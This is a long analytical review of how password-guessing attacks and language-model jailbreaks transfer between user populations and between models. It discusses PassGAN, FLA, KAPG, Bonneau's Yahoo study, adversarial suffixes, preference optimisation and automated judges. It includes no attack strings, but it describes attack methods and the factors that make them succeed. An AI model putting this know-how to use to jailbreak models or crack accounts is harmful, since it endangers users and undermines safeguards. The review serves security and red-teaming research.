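A limited grasp of detail does not seem to protect a model much from transfer loss. PassGAN should lose least if it did, but it loses over three times as much as PassFlow across cultures. VGPT2 loses almost as much as FLA across cultures and slightly more across communities, though its success rate on its training population is only a quarter of FLA's. FLA, the strongest model, loses less than PassGPT in both settings. Weakness might help a little, since the two strongest models have the largest cross-culture losses, but PassFlow accounts for most of the apparent link between weakness and smaller losses.

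The gains on LinkedIn are also small. PassGAN's home score varied between 2.52% and 4.87% as Corrias and colleagues changed the amount of training data, with no steady trend, so a rise from 3.99% to 4.72% could be chance. They trained each model only once per dataset and length limit, so there is no direct measure of how much scores vary between runs. PassFlow's gain is harder to dismiss as chance, because its home score on LinkedIn stayed between 6.84% and 7.13%, whereas it scored 8.16% after training on RockYou.

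PassFlow and PLR-GAN both adjust their guesses after early hits, which lets them learn about the target during the attack. PLR-GAN still loses 49% across cultures, so this adjustment alone probably doesn't explain PassFlow's resilience. The two models also have similar home scores and gain little from extra training data. Unlike PLR-GAN, PassFlow adds random noise to avoid repeating guesses. The noise makes its passwords less like real ones and may also tie them less closely to the source, but no experiment in MAYA isolates that effect. One could test the original explanation more cleanly by training the same kind of model at several sizes and checking whether the smaller versions lose less.

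The data cleaning could also make weak models appear to transfer well. The researchers deleted every password in LinkedIn's test set from LinkedIn's training data. In describing the procedure, they don't say whether they also deleted those passwords from RockYou's training data before testing on LinkedIn. If they didn't, the model trained on RockYou had an unfair advantage, which would matter most for weak models because their correct guesses are mostly common passwords. All the losses in MAYA would then be somewhat too low.

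### PassLLM and KAPG

Newer work builds on large language models or adds information from outside the leaks. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, USENIX Security Symposium 2025) presented PassLLM, which adapts an existing language model to guess passwords. In trawling tests on 11 datasets, its success rates were generally 2.87% to 17.07% higher than those of its closest rival. That range compares two methods and doesn't measure transfer loss in either sense, because a method can beat its rival by 17% on a new site even if its success rate there is half what it was on the site it was trained on.

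KAPG combines a Markov model with a store of outside vocabulary. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *KAPG*, tested it on six English and six Chinese datasets, both within sites and across them. When every method trained on 1.8 million passwords, KAPG's success rate was on average 74.7% higher than its rivals' across sites and 36.5% higher within them. These averages cover only three rivals, all based on Markov models or grammars, and the differences among them are large.

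| Rival method | Within a site | Across sites |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG | 50.6% | 100.7% |
| OMEN, a Markov model | 22.4% | 29.6% |
| CKL_PCFG, a newer grammar | 1.3% | 4.1% |

Against FLA and RFGuess, a method based on decision trees, Yang and colleagues found no real advantage in either setting.

KAPG's success rate was 1.506 times the PCFG's within sites and 2.007 times across them. The ratio of the second number to the first is 1.33, so the share of within-site success that KAPG kept across sites was about a third larger than the PCFG's. The shares themselves can't be worked out from these figures, since KAPG could have kept 80% and the PCFG 60%, or 40% and 30%. With only 180,000 training passwords, the ratio is 1.80, which suggests that outside vocabulary helps most when leaked data is scarce.

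Yang and colleagues took these measurements at 10²⁵ guesses, more than any program in the study could produce. At the speed they report for KAPG, about 588,000 guesses a second, it would take about 540 billion years, so they instead estimated how many guesses each password would need from the probability that the model gives it. This standard technique allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible, but a success rate at 10²⁵ guesses is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can make 500 million would do.

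Transfer loss also affects defenders, because a strength meter trained on the wrong users may rate a guessable password as strong. Yang and colleagues built a meter from KAPG, trained it on passwords from Dodonew, a Chinese shopping site, and used it to rate passwords from RockYou. They measured how closely the meter's ranking of the passwords matched their ranking by popularity, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The meter scored 0.42, and 0.46 after they gave it a million RockYou passwords. A meter based on FLA scored 0.31 without RockYou data.

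### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Putting MAYA, PassLLM and KAPG in one table would not show which attack transfers best, because of how the MAYA and KAPG experiments were set up.

| | MAYA | KAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Training passwords | Up to about 40 million | 180,000 or 1.8 million |
| Test passwords | A fifth of each dataset | 200,000 |
| Duplicates in the test set | Removed | Kept |
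| Password length | Up to 12 characters | 5 to 20 characters |
| Budget | 500 million guesses | 10²⁵ guesses, estimated |

Both studies include FLA, but in different sizes. Corrias and colleagues built it with 1,000 units in each of its three main layers, and Yang and colleagues used 200. A guessing method that matches FLA in one study may therefore not match it in the other.

Datasets with the same name can differ too. In MAYA, Corrias and colleagues use a Gmail leak of 4.9 million passwords and list its users as Russian. In KAPG, Yang and colleagues use a Gmail leak of 1.4 million passwords and list it as English. MAYA's Taobao leak has 7.5 million passwords and dates from 2012, while KAPG's has 15 million and dates from 2016. A transfer "from RockYou to Gmail" could therefore be a transfer between languages in one study but not in the other.

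Published comparisons of PassGPT and PassGAN vary widely. The abstract of *PassGPT* (2023) reports that the model guesses twice as many unseen passwords as earlier GAN-based methods like PassGAN. *PassGPT+* (2026), which introduces a successor, puts its advantage over PassGAN at roughly 20%. In MAYA, PassGPT's average success rate is more than four times PassGAN's when the training and test passwords come from the same dataset. These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, since the gap depends on the test data and the number of guesses allowed, but they can't be combined into a single ranking.

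The newest methods, PassLLM and PassGPT+, start from language models already trained on large amounts of text, and leaked password lists have circulated on the web for years. If that text included passwords from the target site, the test would be contaminated, and a low transfer loss could partly reflect memorization.

### How cleaning changes the score

Counting duplicate passwords can greatly change a score. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, KAPG matched 14,855 passwords from CSDN, a Chinese programmers' forum, with ten guesses. In MAYA, which counts only distinct passwords, ten guesses could never match more than ten. Duplicates also affect measurements of transfer. Suppose a test includes ten people from each of two sites. Five people on the first site and two on the second share the same common password, and everyone else has a unique one. The attacker's list contains the common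 password, which appeared in the training data, and one unique password from each site. If duplicates count, the list matches six of ten passwords on the first site and three of ten on the second. If only distinct passwords count, it matches two of six and two of nine.

| What counts | First site | Second site | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every account | 6 of 10, or 60% | 3 of 10, or 30% | 50% |
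| Each distinct password | 2 of 6, or 33% | 2 of 9, or 22% | 33% |
| Distinct passwords not seen in training | 1 of 5, or 20% | 1 of 8, or 12.5% | 38% |

The attack is the same in every row, but its source drop ranges from 33% to 50%. The first row is useful for estimating how many accounts are at risk, and the last for testing whether a model has learned anything beyond its training data. The last row corresponds to the older practice of deleting training passwords from the test set. MAYA instead deletes test passwords from the training set, which keeps common passwords in the test but makes them harder for the model to produce.

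Counting distinct passwords probably understates the share of accounts at risk. Nearly 90% of the distinct passwords in MAYA's test sets occur only once, and FLA matches 47% of the passwords in the rarest 90% but 83% of those in the most common 5%. Each of those common passwords may belong to many accounts. Corrias and colleagues don't split their cross-site results by frequency, so it is unclear how much this changes the transfer losses.

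Duplicates had already been removed from some leaks before any researcher cleaned them. MAYA's LinkedIn data contains 60.65 million passwords, of which 60.59 million are distinct. Its RockYou data contains 32.6 million, of which only 14.3 million are distinct. A model trained on the LinkedIn list can't learn which passwords are most popular, because almost every password appears only once. Part of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from how the lists were compiled rather than how each site's users choose passwords.

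The limits on length and characters affect some sites more than others. MAYA's 12-character maximum excludes about 18% of LinkedIn's passwords and 16% of 000webhost's, but only 3.5% of RockYou's. Longer passwords are harder to guess, so the true difference in difficulty between these sites is probably larger than the home scores suggest. Excluding other alphabets could make cultures look more alike than they are, since it would remove any Mail.ru passwords written in Cyrillic.

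### The age of the leaks

MAYA's datasets all date from 2009 to 2016, and the most recent leak in KAPG is from 2020, from the math help site Mathway. Neither study can show how well these old lists work against passwords people choose now, although an attacker today might well use the same lists.

The experiments also don't separate the age of the leaks from the differences they are meant to measure. RockYou's passwords leaked in 2009 and 000webhost's in 2015, so a test between them involves a six-year gap as well as two communities. Half of the twelve pairs in MAYA's two matrices train on a later leak to guess an earlier one. For FLA, the average target shortfall is 50% for these six pairs and 44% for the six that train on the earlier leak. With so few sites, the difference could easily come from something other than time. For example, four of the six pairs that train on the later leak have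 RockYou as the target, where the home score is highest.

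## Password choices compared across languages, groups and sites

Leaked password lists differ in age, site rules and cleaning as well as in who chose the passwords, so an attack trained on one list can do worse on another for several reasons. Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, removed most of these differences by comparing groups of users on a single service, Yahoo, over the same 48 hours in May 2011. The sample covered 69,301,337 people, more than twice as many as the RockYou leak.

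### Groups of Yahoo users

Bonneau could see whether two groups favoured the same passwords without ever seeing the passwords themselves. A server in front of Yahoo's login machines added the same secret random value to every password and converted the result into a *hash*, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A password therefore produced the same hash in every group. The experimenters destroyed the secret value before the analysis, so nobody could hash a guess and look for a match. The server also kept a separate tally for each group, because a record of each person's traits might have identified individuals.

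The server tallied 328 groups, though many were too small to use. Some were based on details users had given Yahoo, such as their age, gender and preferred language. Others were based on behaviour, such as how often users had changed their password or whether they had used Yahoo's shopping service.

Every group chose weak passwords. Bonneau's figures imply that ten guesses per account, using a group's own most common passwords, would open between about 0.5% and 5.5% of its accounts. This range doesn't measure how well guesses based on one group's passwords transfer to another group, since two groups can be equally easy to guess while favouring entirely different passwords.

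Bonneau measured transfer by trying each group's 1,000 most common passwords on other groups. Here are the results for five of the 11 languages.

| Users' language | Own list | Global list | Worst list from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 7.9% | 3.4% (Korean) |
| French | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.1% (Vietnamese) |
| Greek | 13.4% | 8.6% | 7.4% (French) |
| Korean | 5.8% | 2.8% | 1.8% (French) |
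| Portuguese | 11.1% | 5.1% | 2.9% (Vietnamese) |

According to the abstract, an attacker never gains more than a factor of two by switching from the best global list to one made for a particular population. The largest gain reported in the paper is slightly higher, a factor of 2.2 for Portuguese speakers, which is a target shortfall of 54%. The global list loses almost nothing on English speakers, who make up 81% of the sample and so largely determine what is on it. Lists from a single other language do worse than the global list. The largest gap is on French speakers, where the French list does 4.8 times as well as the Vietnamese list.

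Differences in gender, age and country matter less. The men's list did 13% worse on women's accounts than the women's own list, and lists from another age group or another English-speaking country did up to about a quarter worse. All these losses are probably a little too high, because Bonneau tested each group's own list on the same accounts it was drawn from, which raises the score that other lists are compared with.

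Some passwords were popular in every group. The most common one appeared on at least 0.14% of accounts in each group, and eight appeared on at least 0.01%. Bonneau speculated that these were strings of digits, which work in any language. But the third most common password overall was nearly 100 times rarer in some groups.

In the *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus* (2015), Bonneau later published slightly altered counts for 51 sets of users. The counts show how concentrated a group's choices are, but not whether two groups chose the same passwords, so other researchers can't use them to recompute the language table.

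### How small and large losses can both be right

Bonneau concluded that an attacker loses surprisingly little by using the wrong list. In MAYA's cross-culture tests, by contrast, FLA had target shortfalls of 45% to 64%. Bonneau's headline figure, a factor of two, is equivalent to a target shortfall of 50%, so the two results are closer than they sound. That figure also describes a global list, whereas FLA had trained on a single foreign site. The nearest equivalent in Bonneau's data is a list from one language tried on speakers of another. The average target shortfall over all 110 such pairs is 58%, the same as FLA's unweighted average. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different languages, budgets and ways of counting, but the size of the shortfall suggests that using the wrong language can greatly reduce an attacker's success even at 1,000 guesses.

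Bonneau stopped at 1,000 guesses because estimates for rarer passwords would have been unreliable, even with 69 million users, about 42.5% of whom had a password that nobody else in the sample had. Corrias and colleagues allowed 500 million guesses and counted each distinct password once, so rare passwords dominate their scores.

A hypothetical site with 100 accounts shows how much this can matter. Ten people use a password that is popular everywhere, and five use one that is popular only among speakers of their language. Another 60 each have a different password built from words or names in that language, and the other 25 have random passwords. A local attacker has trained on passwords from speakers of that language, and a foreign attacker has trained on passwords from speakers of another.

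With two guesses, the local attacker opens 15 accounts. The foreign attacker opens ten, because its second guess is a password that is popular elsewhere. With millions of guesses, the local attacker finds every password except the random ones, while the foreign attacker finds the globally popular password and, say, 15 of the 60 local ones.

| What the test counts | Local attacker | Foreign attacker | Target shortfall |
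|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, two guesses | 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 33% |
| Accounts, millions of guesses | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 67% |
| Distinct passwords, millions of guesses | 62 of 87 | 16 of 87 | 74% |

The users are the same in every row. The larger budget doubles the loss because the extra guesses reach passwords that only a local attacker would think of. Counting distinct passwords instead of accounts raises the loss again, because ten accounts with the same easy password count as one. Real losses don't have to grow with the budget, though. If both attackers could make enough guesses to find nearly every password, the loss would shrink towards zero.

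### Similar datasets

If differences between populations cause the losses, attacks should transfer better between more similar datasets. Parish and colleagues tested this with their six guessing tools and six datasets of readable passwords: RockYou, 000webhost, Twitter, the dating sites Mate1 and Fling, and the paid-survey site ClixSense.

One of the measures of similarity that Parish and colleagues use is a generalised version of the *Jaccard index* that takes account of each password's popularity. The ordinary index is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose five people on one site chose the passwords A, A, A, B and C, and five on another chose A, A, B, B and D. The sites share two of four distinct passwords, so the ordinary index is 2/4, or 0.5. The generalised version takes the smaller and the larger of each password's two counts, then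 divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. For A, B, C and D, the smaller counts are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the larger are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the generalised index is 3/7, or 0.43.

When two samples are the same size, the generalised index equals (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, so unique passwords distort both measures in the same way. A difference in sample size also distorts the index. A list of a million passwords can't score above 0.1 against a list of ten million, even if the larger list contains the entire smaller one.

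The other measure compares how often each combination of length and number of character types occurs, ignoring the passwords themselves. Both measures correlated at about 0.6 with success. Training set size had a correlation of only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. Training on ClixSense, the smallest dataset with 2.2 million passwords, gave an average success rate of 33.7% at 300 million guesses, compared with 30.3% for RockYou, which is about 15 times larger.

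That comparison is somewhat biased against RockYou as training data, because Parish and colleagues never tested a dataset on itself. Only tools trained on other datasets, such as ClixSense, could score on RockYou's easy passwords. The correlation has the same weakness, since a pair of datasets can have a high success rate simply because the target is easy. The six datasets also provide only 15 similarity values, and because similarity is the same in both directions, it can't explain why an attack often transfers better one way than the other. The results support a link between similarity and success, but they don't show how much of the target shortfall similarity explains.

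An administrator can calculate the generalised index even when the site stores its passwords only as hashes. Passwords are therefore unusual because someone can measure the distance to a target without seeing the passwords themselves, though they still need access to the target's data.

### The effect of password rules

000webhost, which apparently required passwords to mix letters and digits, was the least similar to the other five datasets. Training on it hurt some tools much more than others. At 300 million guesses, Parish and colleagues' simplest tool, which only replays its training passwords, matched 15.4% of other sites' passwords after training on 000webhost, compared with an average of 30.5% over all training sets. Their neural network, a version of FLA, matched 39.6%, close to its average of 40.8%. A list made under a strict rule contains few passwords that break the rule, but a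 program that learns how people build passwords can produce some that do.

Training on 000webhost seemed to reduce FLA's performance more in MAYA than in Parish and colleagues' comparison. However, Corrias and colleagues compare 000webhost with the target's own data in MAYA, which is a harder standard than the average over training sets from other sites that Parish and colleagues use.

A mild password rule may change very little. Yahoo used two registration forms, one with no minimum length and one with a six-character minimum and a graphic showing password strength. By Bonneau's measures, ten guesses per account would open about 1.7% of accounts created with the first form and 2.0% of those created with the second. Yahoo did not assign the forms at random, so this is only weak evidence of the rule's effect. Corrias and colleagues found LinkedIn and 000webhost the hardest targets and attribute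 this to stricter rules, but those sites also have different users.

### Predicting a group's passwords from other information

An attacker or administrator may know something about a site's users without having any of their passwords. Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso (2023), in *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines*, tested whether this knowledge can be used in place of the passwords. Their model learns from the leaked data of thousands of sites how a group's email addresses relate to the passwords the group chooses. It then adapts to a new site using the email addresses alone. If many of the addresses are Polish, for example, it gives more weight to Polish passwords.

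It is designed to avoid a trade-off in ordinary models between doing well on average across populations and doing well on each one. Pasquini and colleagues trained one ordinary model on Polish passwords, one on Hungarian passwords and one on both. The combined model had the best average over the two countries, but in each country it did worse than the model trained only on that country's passwords.

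In the main test, the adaptive model was trained on 10,054 leaked sites and tested on 1,766 others, excluding people who also appeared in the training data. Within the first 100 guesses, it matched 3.4 times as many passwords on average as an ordinary model trained on the same leaks. The advantage shrank as the number of guesses grew.

Knowledge of a population can matter a great deal at small budgets. In this test it mattered less at large ones, which is the opposite of the pattern at the imaginary site above. The gain is also larger than any Bonneau found over a global list, possibly because sites in this collection have about 10,000 users on average and so may be much narrower communities than all the Yahoo users who prefer French.

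Pasquini and colleagues also compared the adaptive model with models trained only on sites in the target's language. The adaptive model did about as well or slightly better across six languages. When they trained it only on English-language sites, it had no significant advantage over an ordinary English model. This suggests that the adaptive model did well partly because it could learn from other populations without treating them all as a single population.

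The test sites were new to the model but came from the same collection of breaches as the training sites. Weak passwords are also overrepresented in the collection, since many passwords were probably readable only because someone had already cracked them. Success rates on a typical site could be lower.

The baseline for target shortfall is the score of a model trained on the target's own passwords. Pasquini and colleagues object that this training is unrealistic because administrators hold only hashes of the passwords. Yang and colleagues defend it because a site can leak more than once. When no earlier leak exists, target shortfall still measures the value of the missing data, but no real attacker could achieve the baseline score.

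### Guessing one person's password at a second site

The attacks described so far are all trawling attacks, which guess passwords across a population. A targeted attack can start with one person's leaked password and try to guess that person's password elsewhere. *MoPE* (2025) treats trawling and targeted guessing as separate tasks with separate data. Trawling needs only a list of passwords, but studying reuse requires records that link several passwords to one user. In the targeted task, "source" and "target" mean two passwords belonging to the same person, not two populations.

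*Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents KNNGuess, a model for this second task. Li and Wang matched accounts by email address across leaks, trained the model on how people's passwords differ between two sites, and tested it on people's passwords at another site. Within 100 guesses, KNNGuess found the passwords of 25.40% of what they call common users and 10.26% of "security-savvy" users. These rates exclude people who used exactly the same password on both sites; including them raises the rates to 47.10% and 26.61%.

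In Bonneau's study, 1,000 guesses from the best list for a language opened between 4.4% and 14.9% of accounts. KNNGuess does better with 100 guesses because it uses each person's old password. Matching each old password to the wrong person would leave the two populations exactly as similar as before, but most of this advantage would disappear. Some successes would remain because KNNGuess also tries popular passwords, which made up about 18% of its correct guesses in Li and Wang's analysis.

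The gap between 25.40% and 10.26% isn't a transfer loss, because neither figure is the other attack's score on the population it was trained on, and the two groups aren't really different kinds of people. Li and Wang call users security-savvy mainly because they have accounts at 000webhost, whose users are often web administrators. But the study counts the same person as a common user when the attack uses their 000webhost password to guess their LinkedIn password, and as security-savvy when it uses the LinkedIn password to guess the 000webhost one. The label therefore depends on the site under attack, and 000webhost's password rules could account for some of the difference.

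The study involves one kind of transfer between populations, since KNNGuess learns how people change their passwords for one site and applies this to another. To measure the loss from this transfer, Li and Wang would also have needed to test each model on new users of the site it was trained on, and to train another model on the target site.

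## Controlled tests of jailbreak transfer between models

A jailbreak is harder to score than a password guess, which either matches or doesn't, because a model can respond differently each time and someone has to decide whether the response counts as harmful. In a controlled test, researchers run the same inputs on every model and judge all the responses in the same way, whereas in public contests each contestant chooses what to try.

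### The claim of universal transfer

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings of apparently meaningless text that made language models comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on small open models and reported that some also worked on commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues put the success rate of strings developed on Vicuna, one of the open models, at around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

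Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that such strings fail to transfer to some models, although the earlier result had led to a belief that they would work on almost any. They repeated the search on the three combinations of source models that had worked well in 2023, producing three strings for each combination. On 13 open models, they measured how much each string raised the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered. Some strings transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B.

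Meade and colleagues also reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5. The two papers therefore differ more over how widely the 2023 results hold than over the results themselves.

The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had all gone through *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Other models had only learned to imitate examples of good responses. To compare the two kinds of training, Meade and colleagues made three imitation-trained versions of the base Llama 2 7B model. These were much easier to jailbreak than the preference-optimised version. An evaluator who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed most of this difference, because without any attack the imitation-trained versions answered only 0.2% to 4.8% of them, compared with none for the preference-optimised version. All four started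 from the same base model, so the difference probably comes from the later training.

Preference-optimised models were also poor sources of attacks. Three strings developed on Llama 2 13B raised its own rate of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points, or three harmful responses in 75 tries, all from one string. When an attack barely works on the model it was developed on, its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after at most 24 hours, so a longer search might have found stronger attacks.

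Their main scores use the same 25 requests on which they developed the strings, so the home scores are not held-out results. But four imitation-trained models were more vulnerable on 25 new requests than on the original ones, so the strings carried over to new requests better than to new models. Newer models have superseded all 13 in the study and the commercial models attacked in 2023.

### Strength and similarity as predictors

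Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined each of 33 existing jailbreak strategies with each of 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. GPT-4o-mini rated how helpful and harmful the roughly two million responses were.

Angell and colleagues counted an input as working on the target model if the highest of its ten scores there was above 0.5. They then tested whether an input's strength on the source model, measured as the mean of its ten scores there, predicted whether it would work on the target.

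They measure prediction with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target had a higher source strength than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two inputs with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 work on the target, and two with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 fail. The success has the higher strength in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

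The AUROC is not a transfer rate. If only one input in a thousand works on the target and that input is also the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 although the transfer rate is 0.1%. The AUROC can also be 0.5 even when 90% of inputs work on the target.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded how each model represented them internally. For each model, they linked every instruction to the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its *nearest neighbours*. The similarity of two models is the Jaccard index of their links. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which means agreeing on about 67 of the 100 neighbours.

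Transfer, as measured by AUROC, was never weak between very similar models. It varied between less similar models, and some of those pairs had a high AUROC. One model's strong jailbreaks are therefore likely to work on a very similar model, but low similarity doesn't rule out transfer. When the researchers made one model more like another, jailbreaks transferred better between them, which supports a causal link.

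The 380 ordered pairs provide only 190 separate results, because similarity is the same in both directions and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both. They report a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B. They also chose the layer to compare because it best predicted transfer, so the similarity measure may predict transfer less well for new models, and newer releases have superseded all 20.

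Averaging over both directions can also hide large differences. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) produced 10,000 attack strings for each of four older models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Strings developed on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than strings developed on Qwen did to Llama, which was the harder of the two to jailbreak. A symmetric measure of similarity can't explain this difference, just as it couldn't for pairs of password datasets.

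Ball and colleagues also found that a string developed for one request was only slightly more likely to work on a request with a similar meaning. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. A much better predictor was how far a string shifted the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusal. This shift helps explain why some attacks work more widely than others, but measuring it requires access to the attacked model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

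### Models with the same training

Models can be similar because they learned from the same text, or because they are modified copies of one original. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of a billion parameters each, which came from three separate *pretraining* runs on each of 25 collections of text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

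They ran 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts on every model, collected 20 responses to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The table compares three kinds of pair. The correlations allow for the random variation from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation between refusal patterns | Drop on the first model's strongest prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable |
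|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 6.9% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 8.1% | 58.7% |

Most of the loss appears as soon as the pretraining run changes, even if the data stays the same. Repeating a run with the same starting values and data order didn't restore the match. The correlation between the repeated runs was 0.844, much closer to the value for a new run than to the value for two copies of one model.

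The third column is close to a source drop. Chang and colleagues used half of the first model's responses to pick the tenth of prompts that worked best on it, then scored the model on the other half so that lucky responses wouldn't inflate the score. The drop of 6.9% is small, partly because strong prompts tend to work on all these models.

The ranking of attacks carries over less well. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on its copy in 67% of pairs, but it was the best on a model from a new run with the same data in only 27%. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new run reversed their order about a quarter of the time. An evaluator could therefore estimate fairly well how often one model's strong jailbreaks would work on a related model, but still misidentify the most dangerous attack.

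The choice of training text accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreak prompts succeeded against a model overall, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These figures don't show which prompts succeeded.

These results don't contradict Meade and colleagues' finding that different safety training can make the same base model more or less vulnerable, since Chang and colleagues gave all the models in their main comparison the same safety data. Their models are recent, but the largest have only a billion parameters, so the numbers may not hold for leading commercial models.

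### Transfer rates for published methods

Most of these studies use either one attack method or a fixed set of inputs. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, compared 13 published methods. It developed attacks on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tested them on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The method that transferred best, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded 43.4% of the time on average.

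They also report a *transfer ratio*, which is transfer success divided by home success, or one minus the source drop. The ratio exceeds 1 for three methods, which suggests these attacks succeeded more often when moved to a new model. The table gives the published ratios for six of the 13 methods. The second column averages each method's success rates on the four source models, and the last column divides average transfer success by that average.

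| Method | Home success | Transfer success | Published ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

In the last column, no method succeeds more often on other models than on the model its attacks were developed on. The published figures are averages of separate ratios, so a single source model on which attacks rarely succeed can dominate the average. For example, DrAttack succeeded on 49.5% of attempts against DeepSeek-V3 but only 2.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If attacks developed on Claude worked 10% of the time on weaker models, Claude alone would contribute a ratio of 4.

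Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source model is better protected than the target. This is plausible, and the same problem of unequal difficulty affects the source drop for passwords. Target shortfall would help separate difficulty from transfer, but measuring it requires attacks developed on the three target models, and the transfer test includes none.

The 43% figure also describes attacks on fairly small open models that newer releases have superseded, and it isn't an estimate for commercial systems. The 13 methods had an average home success of 59.2% on GPT-3.5 and 16.8% on o1-mini, a later OpenAI model. But they averaged 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak.

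*JailBound* (2026) reports transfer from one source, Qwen2.5-14B, to a wider range of targets, including more recent ones. Average success rates on seven small Llama and Qwen models ranged from 24% to 50%. Whether a target came from the source's family made little difference. The three Qwen 2.5 models averaged 41% and the four Llama models 35%, but the most vulnerable of the seven was a Llama. Rates were lowest on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini models fell between those and the small models. Transfer rates alone don't show whether a closed model has a low rate because it differs from the source or because it resists attacks in general.

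### Why text attacks transferred and image attacks did not

*Vision-language models* accept images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image to try to make the model comply with a harmful request. Two studies in 2024 found that such altered images rarely worked on models other than those they were developed on. This was surprising, because images altered to fool one image classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks often work on several language models.

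Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attack enters the model. The vision-language models they tested consist of a language model, a vision model, and an adapter that converts the vision model's output into a form the language model can use. Text reaches every language model as the same words, but images go through the adapter first, and each adapter converts them differently. An altered image therefore acts like an attack on a model's internal representation, which theory predicts will usually fail on a model with a different representation.

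To test this, they developed text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, without any images. Even a single attack's success ranged from 0% to 100% across the targets. Success seemed higher on models built around the same language model as the sources, while sharing a vision component made no clear difference. They also compared how the models represented ordinary images just after the adapter, and no two were alike. When they bypassed the adapter and altered the representation behind it, the attacks transferred, which suggests that the adapter was the obstacle.

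Language models without vision showed the same pattern. Attacks on the internal representation mostly failed between independently developed models but worked among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed slightly in their later training. Like Chang and colleagues' results, this suggests that models derived from the same original share weaknesses that separately trained models don't.

The explanation may not apply to models that process images and text together from the start. One of the 2024 studies found little transfer between these models too, but Gupta and colleagues did not test any. The vision-language models they tested are research models from 2024, well behind current ones.

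### How judges change the measured rate

The 2023 study counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so even nonsense counted as a successful jailbreak. Meade and colleagues mostly used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 study's.

Better automated judges can still differ widely from human judgments. Xu and colleagues compared the overall success rates reported by several automated judges with the rate based on human judgments. A judge that combined several AI evaluators was off by 0.34 percentage points, Llama Guard by 8.33, and a model asked for a simple yes or no by 11.66. Chang and colleagues' main judge estimated that models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but an audit of its decisions lowered the estimate to 27.8%. In a small sample labeled by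 people, copies of one model still matched better than separately trained models, though by less than the judge had indicated.

Ball and colleagues' judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks succeeded. If only 1% did, a judge that labeled every attack a failure would agree with people 99% of the time.

A lenient judge can also make attacks seem to transfer better than they do. Suppose an attack actually succeeds on 50% of attempts against the source model and 10% against the target, a relative drop of 80%. If the judge wrongly counts a tenth of the failures as successes, the rates become 55% and 19%, and the drop shrinks to 65%. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer in their experiments.

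### How sampling and the choice of prompts change it

The number of responses matters at least as much as the judge. The table shows how often at least one try succeeds for an attack that has a 30% chance of working on each independent try against the source and a 5% chance against the target.

| Tries per input | Source | Target | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 59% |
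| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | Under 1% |

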